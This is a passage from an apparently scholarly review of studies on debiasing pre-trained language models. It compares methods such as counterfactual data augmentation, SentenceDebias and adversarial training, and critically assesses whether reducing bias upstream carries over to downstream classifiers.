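GEEP avoided about half of the GLUE loss. It also did better on Winogender, a coreference test with sentences about professions, where accuracy was 50.9% for the original model, 57.3% after full retraining and 64.5% with GEEP. Fatemi and colleagues treat higher accuracy as a sign of less bias, since a model that relies on stereotypes makes mistakes. They do not report accuracy separately for male and female pronouns, which would measure bias more directly.

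GEEP's drop of 13.6 points on CoLA is puzzling. The method leaves the model unchanged for any sentence that doesn't mention a profession, and by Kaneko and colleagues' count, only about 9% of CoLA's validation items mention one. Fatemi and colleagues attribute the remaining forgetting to the loss of the original profession vectors, but it is hard to see how that could affect so many answers. Differences between runs are also an unlikely explanation, because each score averages five seeds.

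### Why other studies found almost no loss

The amount of extra training is one reason. Meade and colleagues trained with CDA for 2,000 steps, while Fatemi and colleagues trained for 100,000. RoBERTa's average GLUE score had dropped to 82.7 after 20,000 steps and to 80.7 after 50,000, so most of the forgetting happened early, but 2,000 steps may be too few to cause much of it.

The choice of model may also matter. When Fatemi and colleagues gave BERT 10,000 steps of the same kind of training, its average GLUE score fell only from 82.0 to 81.3. BERT had originally trained on 16 gigabytes of text that included Wikipedia, so the new sentences were more like its original training data. This comparison changes both the model and the length of training, so it can't separate their effects.

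Kaneko and Bollegala did separate them, by applying context debiasing to five models with the same settings. They chose five of the smaller GLUE tasks (SST-2, MRPC, STS-B, RTE and WNLI) so that fine-tuning would be less likely to compensate. As a control, they also picked the "occupation" and "gendered" words at random from the combined lists.

| Model | Original average | Context debiasing | Random words |
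|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| DistilBERT | 70.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| ELECTRA | 72.0 | 73.6 | 72.6 |
| RoBERTa | 80.6 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| ALBERT | 79.2 | 67.5 | 66.7 |

RoBERTa and ALBERT lost about 12 points, while the other three models changed by less than 2. RoBERTa and ALBERT lost slightly more under the control than under the real method, which suggests that the retraining hurt them rather than the removal of gender information. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that these two models are more sensitive to fine-tuning. A finding that debiasing is harmless to BERT therefore may not apply to another model, even a closely related one.

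Both controls also suggest that a drop in GLUE scores after debiasing doesn't necessarily mean the model relied on stereotypes to do well. RoBERTa lost most of the same accuracy when it trained on ordinary Wikipedia sentences, so a gentler training method could avoid much of the loss without leaving the bias in place.

### Gaps that narrow because everyone does worse

Because GLUE doesn't separate results by group, Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, used Bias in Bios to find out which groups lose performance. They proposed that a debiasing method should substantially narrow the gap between groups without reducing performance for the protected group, which they defined as the group with lower performance before debiasing. The protected group is women for surgeons and men for nurses.

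They compared four methods. CDA alters the training text, and iterative nullspace projection (INLP) alters the vectors. The other two work on the occupation classifier. "Equality of opportunity" pushes it towards equal true positive rates (TPRs) for women and men, and "decoupled classifiers" trains a separate classifier for each gender. The table shows averages over five runs, and the TPR gap is the root mean square of the gaps for the 28 occupations.

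| Method | Accuracy | TPR gap | Women's TPR | Men's TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.89% | 0.1565 | 80.58% | 78.70% |
| Equality of opportunity | 72.81% | 0.1198 | 73.35% | 71.41% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 79.87% | 0.1561 | 80.57% | 78.67% |
| CDA | 79.79% | 0.1415 | 80.56% | 78.51% |
| INLP | 78.14% | 0.1211 | 78.90% | 76.77% |

All four methods narrowed the gap and lowered the TPR of both women and men. Zhu and colleagues conclude that debiasing degraded performance for every group, including the one it was meant to help. This is true, but some of the losses are negligible. CDA lowered the TPR by 0.02 points for women and 0.19 for men while closing about a tenth of the gap, which many developers would consider worthwhile. Decoupled classifiers changed almost nothing. The conclusion rests mainly on equality of opportunity, which lowered each group's TPR by more than 7 points, and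 to a lesser extent on INLP.

The results for single occupations show that a gap can narrow without either group benefiting. Under equality of opportunity, the share of teachers whom the classifier recognised fell from 45.4% to 34.5% for men and from 59.0% to 36.7% for women. The gap shrank from 13.6 points to 2.1, but the rate fell even for men, who were already worse off. For surgeons, the same method cut the men's rate from 62.4% to 40.2% and raised the women's by less than a point.

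INLP did better on surgeons. The women's rate rose from 36.1% to 42.6%, the men's fell from 62.4% to 58.3%, and the gap shrank from 26 points to 16. However, the women's rate varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 9 points. INLP narrowed the gap in 24 of the 28 occupations, and in 12 of those it did so without lowering the rate of the group that started behind. No method did both in more than half of the occupations.

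Whether a smaller gap between groups justifies lower accuracy for everyone depends on how the classifier is used. In Zhu and colleagues' example of a targeted job advertisement, a female surgeon who no longer sees the advertisement gains nothing if more men miss it too. But if the people being classified compete for a fixed number of places, a smaller gap can help the group that was behind, even when the classifier recognises fewer people overall.

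### Reducing one bias and increasing another

A debiasing method can also reduce the bias it targets while increasing one that nobody measured. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) checked for this in ten generative models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. They targeted gender, race, religion and profession bias one at a time, and tested the model for all four after each intervention.

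Two of their methods subtract a bias direction from the model's internal vectors, as hard debiasing does for word embeddings. Logit steering does this at the second-to-last layer, and activation patching does it at the last five layers. A third method, prompt debiasing, adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes before the text. The fourth, BiasEdit, trains small networks that adjust the model's weights until it assigns equal probability to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

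Ten models, four methods and four targets gave 160 interventions. All the measurements come from StereoSet, so they are intrinsic.

The main results use StereoSet's combined score, which improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of the interventions. The score got significantly worse in 31.5% of the 480 tests of biases that an intervention did not target. Chand and colleagues conclude that debiasing significantly worsened the models in most runs, but these figures do not support that claim.

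The combined score falls when a model becomes either more stereotyped or less coherent, so the 31.5% is also not the share of cases in which another bias grew. Chand and colleagues plot the stereotype scores separately and describe many cases in which the targeted bias fell and another rose, but give no percentage. Coherence, measured by a model's preference for meaningful sentences, fell on average in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more. In one BiasEdit run, it fell by more than 20%.

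BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score for the targeted bias in 72.5% of its runs, compared with 45% for prompting, 42.5% for activation patching and 35% for logit steering. However, BiasEdit appears to have trained on the same StereoSet examples that Chand and colleagues used for testing, which would give it an advantage. These percentages can also overstate success because they count every decrease, even one from 50% to 40%, which moves the score away from neutral. The results for religion are the least certain because they rest on 78 examples, so a single example changes the score by 1.3 points.

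Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found similar side effects when they changed the training data instead. They edited Wikipedia text by removing stereotypical sentences, removing every mention of a group, or swapping references to groups, then trained TinyBERT and GPT-2 on the result. Stereotyping usually fell for the targeted group but often rose for others, in patterns they could not predict from the removed text.

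Zheng and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Wikipedia without sentences that mention women. Its stereotype score for women fell from 70.7% to 66.3%, while the score for Black people rose from 64.1% to 65.4% and the score for Christians from 69.8% to 71.0%. Coherence fell by about one point. They used a single random seed and did not test for significance, so increases this small could be due to chance. Like Chand and colleagues, they measured only intrinsic bias, so neither study shows whether an application built on these models would treat the other groups worse.

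## Debiasing RoBERTa before fine-tuning on biographies and toxic comments

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested the idea that bias in a pre-trained model reaches the applications built on it, which they called the bias transfer hypothesis. The strong form holds that stereotypes from pre-training carry over through fine-tuning and cause harm in the finished application. The weak form holds only that the pre-trained model mostly determines such harm, so the fine-tuning data may also contribute. Both forms predict that changing the bias in a pre-trained model and then fine-tuning it as usual will change how the application treats groups.

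### The tasks and the measures

Steed and colleagues used the base version of RoBERTa, with 125 million parameters, on two tasks. The first was Bias in Bios with the pronouns deleted, so that any remaining effect of gender had to come from other words, such as "mother". They measured downstream bias for each occupation as a ratio of true positive rates (TPRs):

TPR ratio = TPR for "she" biographies / TPR for "he" biographies

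A classifier that recognises 60% of female surgeons and 78% of male ones has a TPR ratio of 0.77, meaning it is 1.3 times as likely to recognise the men. The analysis uses the logarithm of the ratio, which is zero when the two rates are equal.

The upstream measure, pronoun ranking, uses sentences such as "She is a nurse" and "He applied for the position of surgeon":

pronoun ranking = log(p_she / π_she) − log(p_he / π_he)

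Here, p is the probability the pre-trained model gives to the version with that pronoun, and π is the same probability when the occupation is hidden. Dividing by π corrects for how common each pronoun is. If revealing the word "nurse" doubles the probability of "she" and halves that of "he", the score is log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39. A positive score means the model associates the occupation with women.

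The second task was to detect toxic comments among just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human annotators had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. Steed and colleagues studied 50 terms for groups of people, such as "gay" and "Muslim". Their downstream measure compares how often the classifier flags harmless comments that contain a term with how often it flags harmless comments in general:

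False positive bias = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, the comment contains the term) / P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0)

A label of 1 means "toxic". The paper's text clearly describes false positives, but its formula swaps the labels and would instead count toxic comments that the classifier misses. The test for upstream bias had RoBERTa complete sentences such as "Muslim people are ..." and used a separate classifier to score how negative the 20 most likely words were.

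### Changing the model

Steed and colleagues changed RoBERTa in three ways before fine-tuning it. They replaced all its weights with random ones, which amounts to skipping pre-training. They added random noise to its input word embeddings. They also applied SentenceDebias, which subtracts gender components from each vector, and scaled those components by a multiplier γ, trying values from −50 to 50. The usual method has γ = 1, and negative values add bias.

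The table shows how strongly the bias scores after each change correlated with the unaltered model's scores across the 28 occupations or 50 terms.

| Task and change | Accuracy | Correlation of upstream bias | Correlation of downstream bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: none | 86.3% | | |
| Biographies: no pre-training | 80.4% | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Biographies: uniform noise | 82.1% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
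| Biographies: Gaussian noise | 78.6% | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Biographies: SentenceDebias, γ = 50 | not given | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Toxic comments: none | 94.3% | | |
| Toxic comments: no pre-training | 67.4% | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Toxic comments: uniform noise | 93.1% | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Toxic comments: Gaussian noise | 80.4% | 0.36 | 0.78 |

Skipping pre-training erased the upstream pattern, but the classifier still favoured men and women in much the same occupations as before. SentenceDebias reduced upstream bias, but the TPR ratios barely changed at any multiplier, and the classifier remained 1.3 times as likely to recognise male surgeons as female ones. On the biographies, uniform noise preserved most of the upstream pattern but altered the downstream pattern more than any other change did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the upstream pattern determines the downstream one.

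The toxic comments were a partial exception. Without pre-training, or with noise, the median bias moved modestly towards zero, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew. Accuracy also fell by 27 points without pre-training, so some of the change in bias may reflect a much worse classifier. On both tasks, giving up pre-training to pursue fairness would sacrifice a lot of accuracy.

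### What a correlation across 28 occupations can show

The correlation of 0.96 shows that the occupations kept their relative positions, but it doesn't measure whether the gaps changed in size. If a method halved the logarithm of every occupation's TPR ratio, the correlation with the original values would be exactly 1. SentenceDebias reduced the upstream scores, for example, and they still had a correlation of 0.87 with the originals. The evidence that the gaps stayed about the same size comes from the plotted ratios and from examples such as the surgeons. An average gap before and after debiasing would have been more direct evidence, but the paper doesn't give one.

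With only 28 occupations, a few extreme ones can also dominate the result. Steed and colleagues found that the TPR ratios were probably not normally distributed, so they also calculated a rank correlation, which was 0.77. This means that about one in nine pairs of occupations changed order. Some of that reordering would happen anyway between two fine-tuning runs of the same model with different random seeds.

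### Separating the model from the fine-tuning data

In the unaltered model, upstream and downstream bias were correlated, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for group terms. That looks like support for the hypothesis, but the two could also share a cause. Both the web text used for pre-training and the biographies used for fine-tuning come from a society in which most nurses are women. Steed and colleagues used a regression to separate the two influences:

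log(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × (pronoun ranking) + β₂ × (share of "she" biographies) + adjustments

The share is the proportion of an occupation's fine-tuning biographies that use "she". The adjustments account for differences between sentence templates and between altered versions of the model.

In the pooled results, the coefficient on the share of "she" biographies, β₂, was 0.633, so a rise of 10 percentage points in that share multiplies the predicted TPR ratio by e^(0.0633), an increase of 6.5%. The coefficient on upstream bias, β₁, was −0.018. Debiasing had reduced the pronoun ranking for nurses by 0.3, and a reduction of that size was associated with an increase of only 0.5% in the TPR ratio. Under the hypothesis, weakening the link between women and an occupation should have lowered the ratio.

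For the unaltered model, the apparent link between upstream and downstream bias disappears once the regression accounts for the fine-tuning data. With upstream bias as the only predictor, its coefficient was positive (0.043) and the regression explained 3% of the variation in downstream bias. Adding the share of "she" biographies turned the coefficient negative (−0.068) and raised the explained variation to 50%. Almost everything the regression explains therefore comes from the fine-tuning data. But Steed and colleagues overstate this result when they write that the fine-tuning data accounts for almost all the downstream bias, because half the variation remains unexplained.

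The negative sign deserves little weight. The regression for the unaltered model has 140 rows, one for each combination of 28 occupations and five templates, but each occupation has only one TPR ratio, which is repeated in five rows. Treating the rows as independent could make the standard errors too small by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. The coefficient on upstream bias is less than four times its standard error and might not remain significant after a correction of that size, although the coefficient on the share of "she" biographies, at 11 times its standard error, easily would.

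The evidence against the hypothesis is weaker for toxic comments. A one-standard-deviation increase in negative sentiment towards a group was associated with a 3.7% higher false positive rate. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% higher rate. These figures aren't directly comparable, because 10 points may be more or less than the typical variation between terms. In the unaltered model, the two coefficients were similar (0.591 and 0.650), so upstream bias still predicted which groups the classifier would treat worse after accounting for the fine-tuning data.

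### Rebalancing and deleting fine-tuning examples

To test whether the share of "she" biographies causes the bias, Steed and colleagues deleted biographies of the majority gender within each occupation until men and women were equally common. The TPR ratios barely changed, and their correlation with the original ratios was 0.94. For the toxic comment task, they deleted comments that mentioned the group terms. The correlation with the original biases was 0.99 when they deleted only the toxic comments containing these terms and 0.93 when they deleted all comments containing them.

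Deleting every mention worked only when Steed and colleagues also skipped pre-training. The biases then averaged about zero and had almost no correlation with the original ones (0.09). This makes sense because a model that has never been trained on the word "gay" has only a random vector for it, while a pre-trained model has already learned how people use the word. Steed and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned its use as an insult from the web. Their classifier labelled "gay" toxic even when the word appeared on its own.

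The toxic comment task therefore had two sources of bias, either of which was enough to bias the classifier. When the fine-tuning data never mentioned a term, the bias came from pre-training. Without pre-training, the model learned the same bias from even a small number of mentions in the fine-tuning data. So a debiased model may pass on less bias and still produce a biased classifier, because it learns the bias again during fine-tuning. Upstream mitigation could then be necessary even though it failed on its own. In the slides for their talk, Steed and colleagues recommend debiasing at both stages, and preferably choosing the data carefully at both.

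The biographies need a different explanation, because Steed and colleagues don't report results for rebalancing the data and also skipping pre-training. They suggest that the share of "she" biographies is only a proxy for bias in the data. Rebalancing changes the number of female nurses in the data, but not how people write about them.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, tested this idea with BERT. Skipping pre-training and adding noise again had little effect on downstream bias, and rebalancing failed again. They then deleted from the biographies the 75 words in BERT's vocabulary whose vectors were closest to those of "he" and "she". With the pre-trained model, this reduced the bias for every occupation. Panda and colleagues found something similar when they masked proxies for gender as well as pronouns. These results suggest that much of the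 bias in occupation classification comes from gendered words other than pronouns. Baksi and colleagues show their results only as plots and do not report accuracy, so it is unclear how much the bias fell and whether accuracy fell too.

Bias that remains after rebalancing the training data doesn't necessarily come from pre-training. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) reweighted training examples to weaken the links between particular words and labels. RoBERTa-large still showed strong evidence of bias on two datasets after fine-tuning on the reweighted examples. But so did networks trained from scratch, so the reweighted data must have contained other sources of bias.

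### Whether SentenceDebias can stand for other methods

The title of Steed and colleagues' paper refers to upstream mitigation in general, but they tested only one debiasing method, SentenceDebias. The test is also less severe than the multiplier γ makes it appear. The method multiplies a vector's component along each gender direction by 1 − γ. At γ = 1 this removes the component, but at γ = 50 it multiplies the component by −49, which reverses and magnifies the gender information, and a classifier can learn to use it in that form. The results at γ = 1 are more relevant to practice, and the TPR ratios hardly changed there either.

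He, Xia and colleagues (*MABEL*, 2022) compared SentenceDebias and context debiasing with two other upstream methods, FairFil and MABEL, by fine-tuning each debiased BERT on Bias in Bios. FairFil passes the model's sentence vectors through a trained filter. MABEL, their own method, takes pairs of sentences in which the first entails the second and adds a copy of each pair with the gendered words swapped. It then trains BERT to give the two sentences in the original pair the same similarity as the two in the swapped copy.

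| Model | Accuracy | Overall gap, in percentage points | Gap by occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 84.14% | 1.19 | 0.144 |
| SentenceDebias | 83.56% | 1.18 | 0.144 |
| Context debiasing | 83.67% | 0.93 | 0.137 |
| FairFil | 83.18% | 0.75 | 0.142 |
| MABEL | 84.85% | 0.60 | 0.132 |

SentenceDebias had the least effect of the four, so it was an unfavourable choice to represent upstream mitigation. MABEL halved the overall gap and slightly raised accuracy. However, the overall gap is essentially the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, so opposite gaps in different occupations can cancel out. The last column avoids this by taking the root mean square of the gaps for individual occupations, and even MABEL reduced that measure by only 8%. On this task, the conclusion of Steed and colleagues holds reasonably well for all four methods.

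This finding may not hold for every task. In coreference resolution, He and colleagues found that the F1 gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences of the harder type was 32.8 points for the original BERT, 31.0 after SentenceDebias and 23.7 after MABEL.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, tested context debiasing, counterfactual data augmentation and extra dropout on seven models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. All three methods generally lowered intrinsic bias. After fine-tuning, the debiased models were less biased than the originals on a sentence-similarity task but more biased on the biographies and on an entailment task. The researchers also measured two of the models every 500 steps during fine-tuning and found that downstream bias grew on all three tasks, in both the original and debiased versions.

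They suggest that the amount of fine-tuning data explains the difference between tasks. The similarity task has 5,700 training examples, compared with 251,000 for the biographies and 392,700 for entailment, so the model has less opportunity to relearn bias. But relearning can't be the whole explanation, because some debiased models were more biased than the originals even early in fine-tuning. This suggests that debiasing had never reduced the kind of bias that mattered for the task.

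### When bias from pre-training survives

Experiments with images support the idea that the amount of fine-tuning data matters. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pre-trained one image model to distinguish men from women and others to recognise traits such as hats. They then fine-tuned each model on photographs of faces to detect 11 other attributes. With 1,024 photographs, starting from the gender model increased bias for four of the 11. The difference disappeared with about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of biographies, so RoBERTa's original biases were unlikely to persist.

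Rebalancing also worked better on images. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. When Wang and Russakovsky raised this share to 30% in the fine-tuning data, the difference between women's and men's false positive rates shrank from 0.46 to 0.27, and the model detected the attribute as well as before. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports that biases can persist even when the fine-tuning data don't contain them. Wang and Russakovsky think their own results are more encouraging because they updated all the model's weights, while the experiments in that paper froze some of the layers.

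The content of the fine-tuning data may matter as much as the number of examples. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested summarisation models on short Wikipedia biographies, replacing each person's name with one from another country. When they changed the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name to "Naoki Tsukahara", a fine-tuned BART model wrote that he was born in Tokyo, although the text still described him as French. BART made this kind of mistake in 27% of summaries with an Asian name and 3% of those with a name from the Americas.

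The mistakes reflected associations already in the pre-trained model. Before fine-tuning, Ladhak and colleagues asked BART to guess people's nationalities from their names alone. The countries it guessed most accurately tended to be the ones it most often inserted wrongly into summaries, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Fine-tuning on cleaner news datasets made the mistakes rarer, but the correlation rose above 0.9. Training only a small set of added weights cut the error rate from 12.9% to 6.7%, but the pattern across countries again stayed much the same.

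Ladhak and colleagues did not debias BART before fine-tuning, so their evidence for transfer is also correlational. But a plausible reason for the contrast with the biographies is that training on news summarisation does little to change a model's associations with names, whereas training on occupation labels directly rewards a classifier for using words that correlate with gender. Upstream mitigation may therefore help more where the fine-tuning data don't reintroduce the same bias. Prompting involves no fine-tuning data, and Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias after Prompting* that biases carry over to prompted models.

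## When mitigation carries over to a new task

Steed and colleagues debiased RoBERTa before fine-tuning it on biographies, and the resulting classifier was about as unfair as it would have been without debiasing. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) debiased the same model while fine-tuning it on one task, then fine-tuned it again on another. The final classifiers were often less biased than ordinary ones. This is the main positive result for upstream mitigation, although some of the improvement came from the extra task rather than the debiasing.

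### Two rounds of fine-tuning

The method splits a classifier into an encoder g, the pre-trained model that turns a text x into a vector, and a head h, the output layer. In the first round, developers fine-tune both parts on an upstream task, such as detecting hate speech on one website, with a penalty for bias added to the usual training loss. They then replace the head with a new, untrained one. In the second round, they fine-tune the encoder and new head on the downstream task without the penalty, so this round needs no list of sensitive words and no labels for people's gender or dialect.

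### Two penalties for bias

Explanation regularization comes from Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. They found that BERT, fine-tuned to detect hate speech, also flagged harmless sentences containing words such as "black" or "Muslim", including a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa. Their penalty discourages the model from relying on a group word by itself. In the version that Jin and colleagues used, the training loss is

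L = ℓ + α Σ φ(w, x)²

Here, ℓ is the ordinary classification loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum covers every listed group word w in the text x. The word's importance, φ(w, x), is how much the model's score for "hate" changes when the word is removed. Suppose "I am a Muslim" has a score of 1.2, which drops to −0.8 without "Muslim". The importance is 2, so with α = 0.03 the penalty is 0.03 × 2² = 0.12.

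Deleting the group words would be simpler, but they help to identify hate speech. When Kennedy and colleagues deleted 25 such words, the share of harmless news sentences that BERT classified correctly rose from 77.8% to 89.8%, but F1 on posts from the social network Gab fell from 67.9 to 63.4. With a strong penalty instead, BERT classified 90.1% of the news sentences correctly and had an F1 of 66.7 on the Gab posts.

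Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, which tries to predict a sensitive attribute a, such as gender, from the encoder's vector. The encoder learns to do the main task while making the adversary fail:

min over g and h, max over the adversary: ℓ(h(g(x)), y) − ℓₐ(adversary(g(x)), a)

Here ℓₐ is the adversary's loss and y is the correct answer to the main task. Because of the minus sign, the adversary is trained to reduce its loss and the encoder is trained to increase it. Jin and colleagues print a plus sign, which would train the encoder to reduce the adversary's loss, but this is probably a slip because their text describes the opposite. In practice, a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary leaves the vector unchanged but flips the sign of the training signal returning to the encoder.

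Information can remain in a model's vectors even when the adversary fails to detect it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network on tweets until its adversary predicted the author's race, inferred from dialect, with 49% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A new classifier with the same design as the adversary, trained on the network's final vectors, reached 56%. In their other experiments, the new classifier reached 57% to 63%.

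Jin and colleagues found that neither penalty worked for every bias. Explanation regularization was ineffective for gender bias, and adversarial training produced useless classifiers when they applied it to group words in hate speech.

### Hate speech: from one website to another

In the main experiment, RoBERTa learned to detect hate speech on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and then on Gab. Jin and colleagues measured bias with 77,000 sentences generated from templates. For each group word z, they calculated the false positive rate (FPR) on sentences containing it, then added up the differences from the overall rate:

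template bias = Σ |FPR for z − overall FPR|

This metric is a total over many words, so a value of 20 does not mean any one group has a false positive rate 20 points higher than average. The evaluation also used news sentences that mention a group but contain no hate speech, so every mistake on them is a false positive.

| Training | F1 on Gab | Template bias | News sentences classified correctly |
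|---|---|---|---|
| Gab only | 49.6 | 20.0 | 72.1% |
| Gab only, with penalty | 43.4 | 4.2 | 81.2% |
| Stormfront without penalty, then Gab | 47.8 | 14.0 | 66.7% |
| Stormfront with penalty, then Gab | 49.9 | 12.2 | 75.3% |

The transferred model had a template bias of 12.2, compared with 20.0 for ordinary fine-tuning, without losing F1. Applying the penalty directly to Gab reduced the bias much further, to 4.2, but lowered F1 by about 6 points.

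Most of the improvement came from training on Stormfront, not from the penalty. As the third row shows, this training lowered template bias to 14.0 without any mitigation, which accounts for about three-quarters of the total drop. The penalty accounts for the remaining 1.8, which is only 1.3 times its standard error over six runs, so chance could explain it.

The penalty's effect is clearer in the opposite direction, from Gab to Stormfront. The model classified 73.1% of news sentences correctly with ordinary fine-tuning, 77.0% after training on Gab without the penalty, and 81.2% with it. The increase from 77.0% to 81.2% is more than six times its standard error. F1 on Stormfront also rose, from 53.7 to 56.4. Template bias fell from 11.5 to 8.3 without the penalty and to 6.9 with it.

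When both rounds used Gab, split into two halves, the penalty mattered most. Template bias was 21.5 with ordinary fine-tuning on the second half, 17.7 after unpenalized training on the first half, and 10.0 after penalized training.

Developers can also apply the penalty in both rounds. For Gab, this lowered template bias to 3.4 and gave an F1 of 44.9, both slightly better than with the penalty on Gab alone. For Stormfront, it raised F1 by about 2 points compared with the penalty on Stormfront alone, but also raised template bias from 3.8 to 4.5.

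### Dialect and gender

Toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless tweets in African American English more often than other harmless tweets. Jin and colleagues transferred a model between two collections of labelled tweets and tested it on 20,000 other tweets that were probably in this dialect, treating all of them as harmless. The ordinary model classified 78.8% correctly, and transfer without mitigation raised this only to 79.0%. Transfer from an adversarially trained model raised it to 81.2%, while accuracy on the target task fell from 91.5% to 91.2%. Adversarial training on the target task did not help (77.5%), so here mitigation worked better when it was done before transfer. But the test includes no tweets in other dialects, so we can't tell from it whether the gap between dialects narrowed.

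For gender, the upstream task was to classify biographies by occupation and the downstream task was coreference resolution. The F1 difference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 for ordinary fine-tuning, which skipped the biographies, 10.5 after training on the biographies without mitigation, and 9.3 after adversarial training on them. Training on biographies therefore made the coreference model more biased, and mitigation offset about half of the increase. That offset is uncertain, because the difference between 10.5 and 9.3 is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

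Mitigation carried over poorly even from one half of the biographies to the other. The average true positive rate (TPR) gap was 13.8 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 12.6 after transfer without mitigation, and 12.0 after transfer with it. Adversarial training directly on the second half reduced the gap to 9.6.

### Several biases at once

A shared encoder would be more useful if it reduced several biases. Jin and colleagues tried this by training one encoder on two or three upstream datasets, with a separate head and penalty for each. Training on Gab and tweets together worked fairly well. Template bias on Stormfront was 11.0 without penalties and 8.4 or 8.9 with them, depending on the dialect penalty.

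Replacing Gab with Stormfront as the upstream hate speech data gave much worse results. With explanation regularization for both biases, template bias on Gab was 12.3, almost the same as the 12.4 without penalties. With adversarial training for dialect, it was 21.3, slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Dialect bias on the target tweets fell by about as much without penalties as with them.

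When gender was added as a third bias, one combination of penalties failed in five of six runs, with coreference F1 below 46 instead of about 76. The one successful run had the lowest gender bias in the study, 4.9, but one success in six attempts is weak evidence. Another combination trained reliably and had a gender bias of 8.7, lower than the 9.9 without penalties but no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

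### Why the effect might survive fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues offer an explanation based on gradients. The gradient ∇φ describes how a group word's importance φ responds to changes in the encoder's weights. If a step of fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, then

change in φ ≈ ∇φ · Δθ

In the hate speech models examined, the first, penalized round of training reduced both φ and its gradient, and both stayed small throughout the second round. Group words therefore started the second round unimportant, and ordinary training did little to make them important again.

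This describes what happened but doesn't fully explain it, because the penalty does not force ∇φ to be small. The gradient of φ² is 2φ∇φ, which is zero whenever φ is zero, however large ∇φ is. A model could therefore have zero penalty and still rely on the word again after one training step. Jin and colleagues leave a closer study of the training process to future work.

Freezing the encoder to keep fine-tuning from undoing mitigation had mixed results at best. On Gab, it lowered template bias from 12.2 to 7.8 but also lowered F1 from 49.9 to 45.4. On Stormfront, it raised template bias from 6.9 to 8.2 and lowered F1 by 9 points. In the dialect experiment, the share of harmless tweets classified correctly fell from 81.2% to 64.8%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder can't adapt to the new task, so the classifier relies on simple cues such as individual words.

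### Combining debiased models with edited task data

In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) asked whether debiasing a model before fine-tuning works better when combined with changes to the fine-tuning data. They tested counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), context debiasing and SentenceDebias on the large versions of BERT and ALBERT. One task was to classify biographies from the seven most female and seven most male occupations in Bias in Bios. The other was to detect toxic comments about women or men.

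They fine-tuned each model on three versions of the data: the original, one with gendered words and names deleted ("scrubbed"), and one with an extra copy of each text in which those words and names were swapped. The table shows the TPR gap for BERT on the biographies.

| Model | Original data | Scrubbed data | Swapped copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.122 |
| CDA | 0.132 | 0.123 | 0.116 |
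| Context debiasing | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.122 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.121 |

On the original data, none of the methods changed the gap by more than 0.005, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03 over ten train-test splits. With ALBERT, two of the three debiased models had slightly larger gaps than the original. Tokpo and colleagues conclude that no method consistently improved downstream fairness by itself.

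Editing the task data helped more. Combining CDA with swapped copies gave the best reported TPR gaps, but on the biographies it improved on swapping alone by only 0.006 for both models, well within the noise. Accuracy stayed at about 98% throughout.

The results on toxic comments better support combining the two in BERT, but not in ALBERT. For BERT, the difference in false positive rates between comments about women and men fell from 0.118 to 0.065 with swapped copies alone and to 0.038 with CDA as well. This lowered accuracy by about half a point on comments about women and 2 points on comments about men. For ALBERT, swapped copies alone reduced the difference from 0.115 to 0.029, and adding CDA raised it to 0.038.

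The smallest difference for BERT, 0.032, came from context debiasing with scrubbed data. But in that setup, accuracy on comments about women averaged only 70%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Some runs had probably failed, which can shrink the difference by itself.

SentenceDebias did improve another fairness measure. Tokpo and colleagues swapped the gendered words in each test biography and measured how much the predicted probability changed. The average change fell from 0.051 with the original BERT to 0.007 after SentenceDebias. The TPR gap barely changed, though, presumably because women's and men's biographies differ in more than their gendered words.

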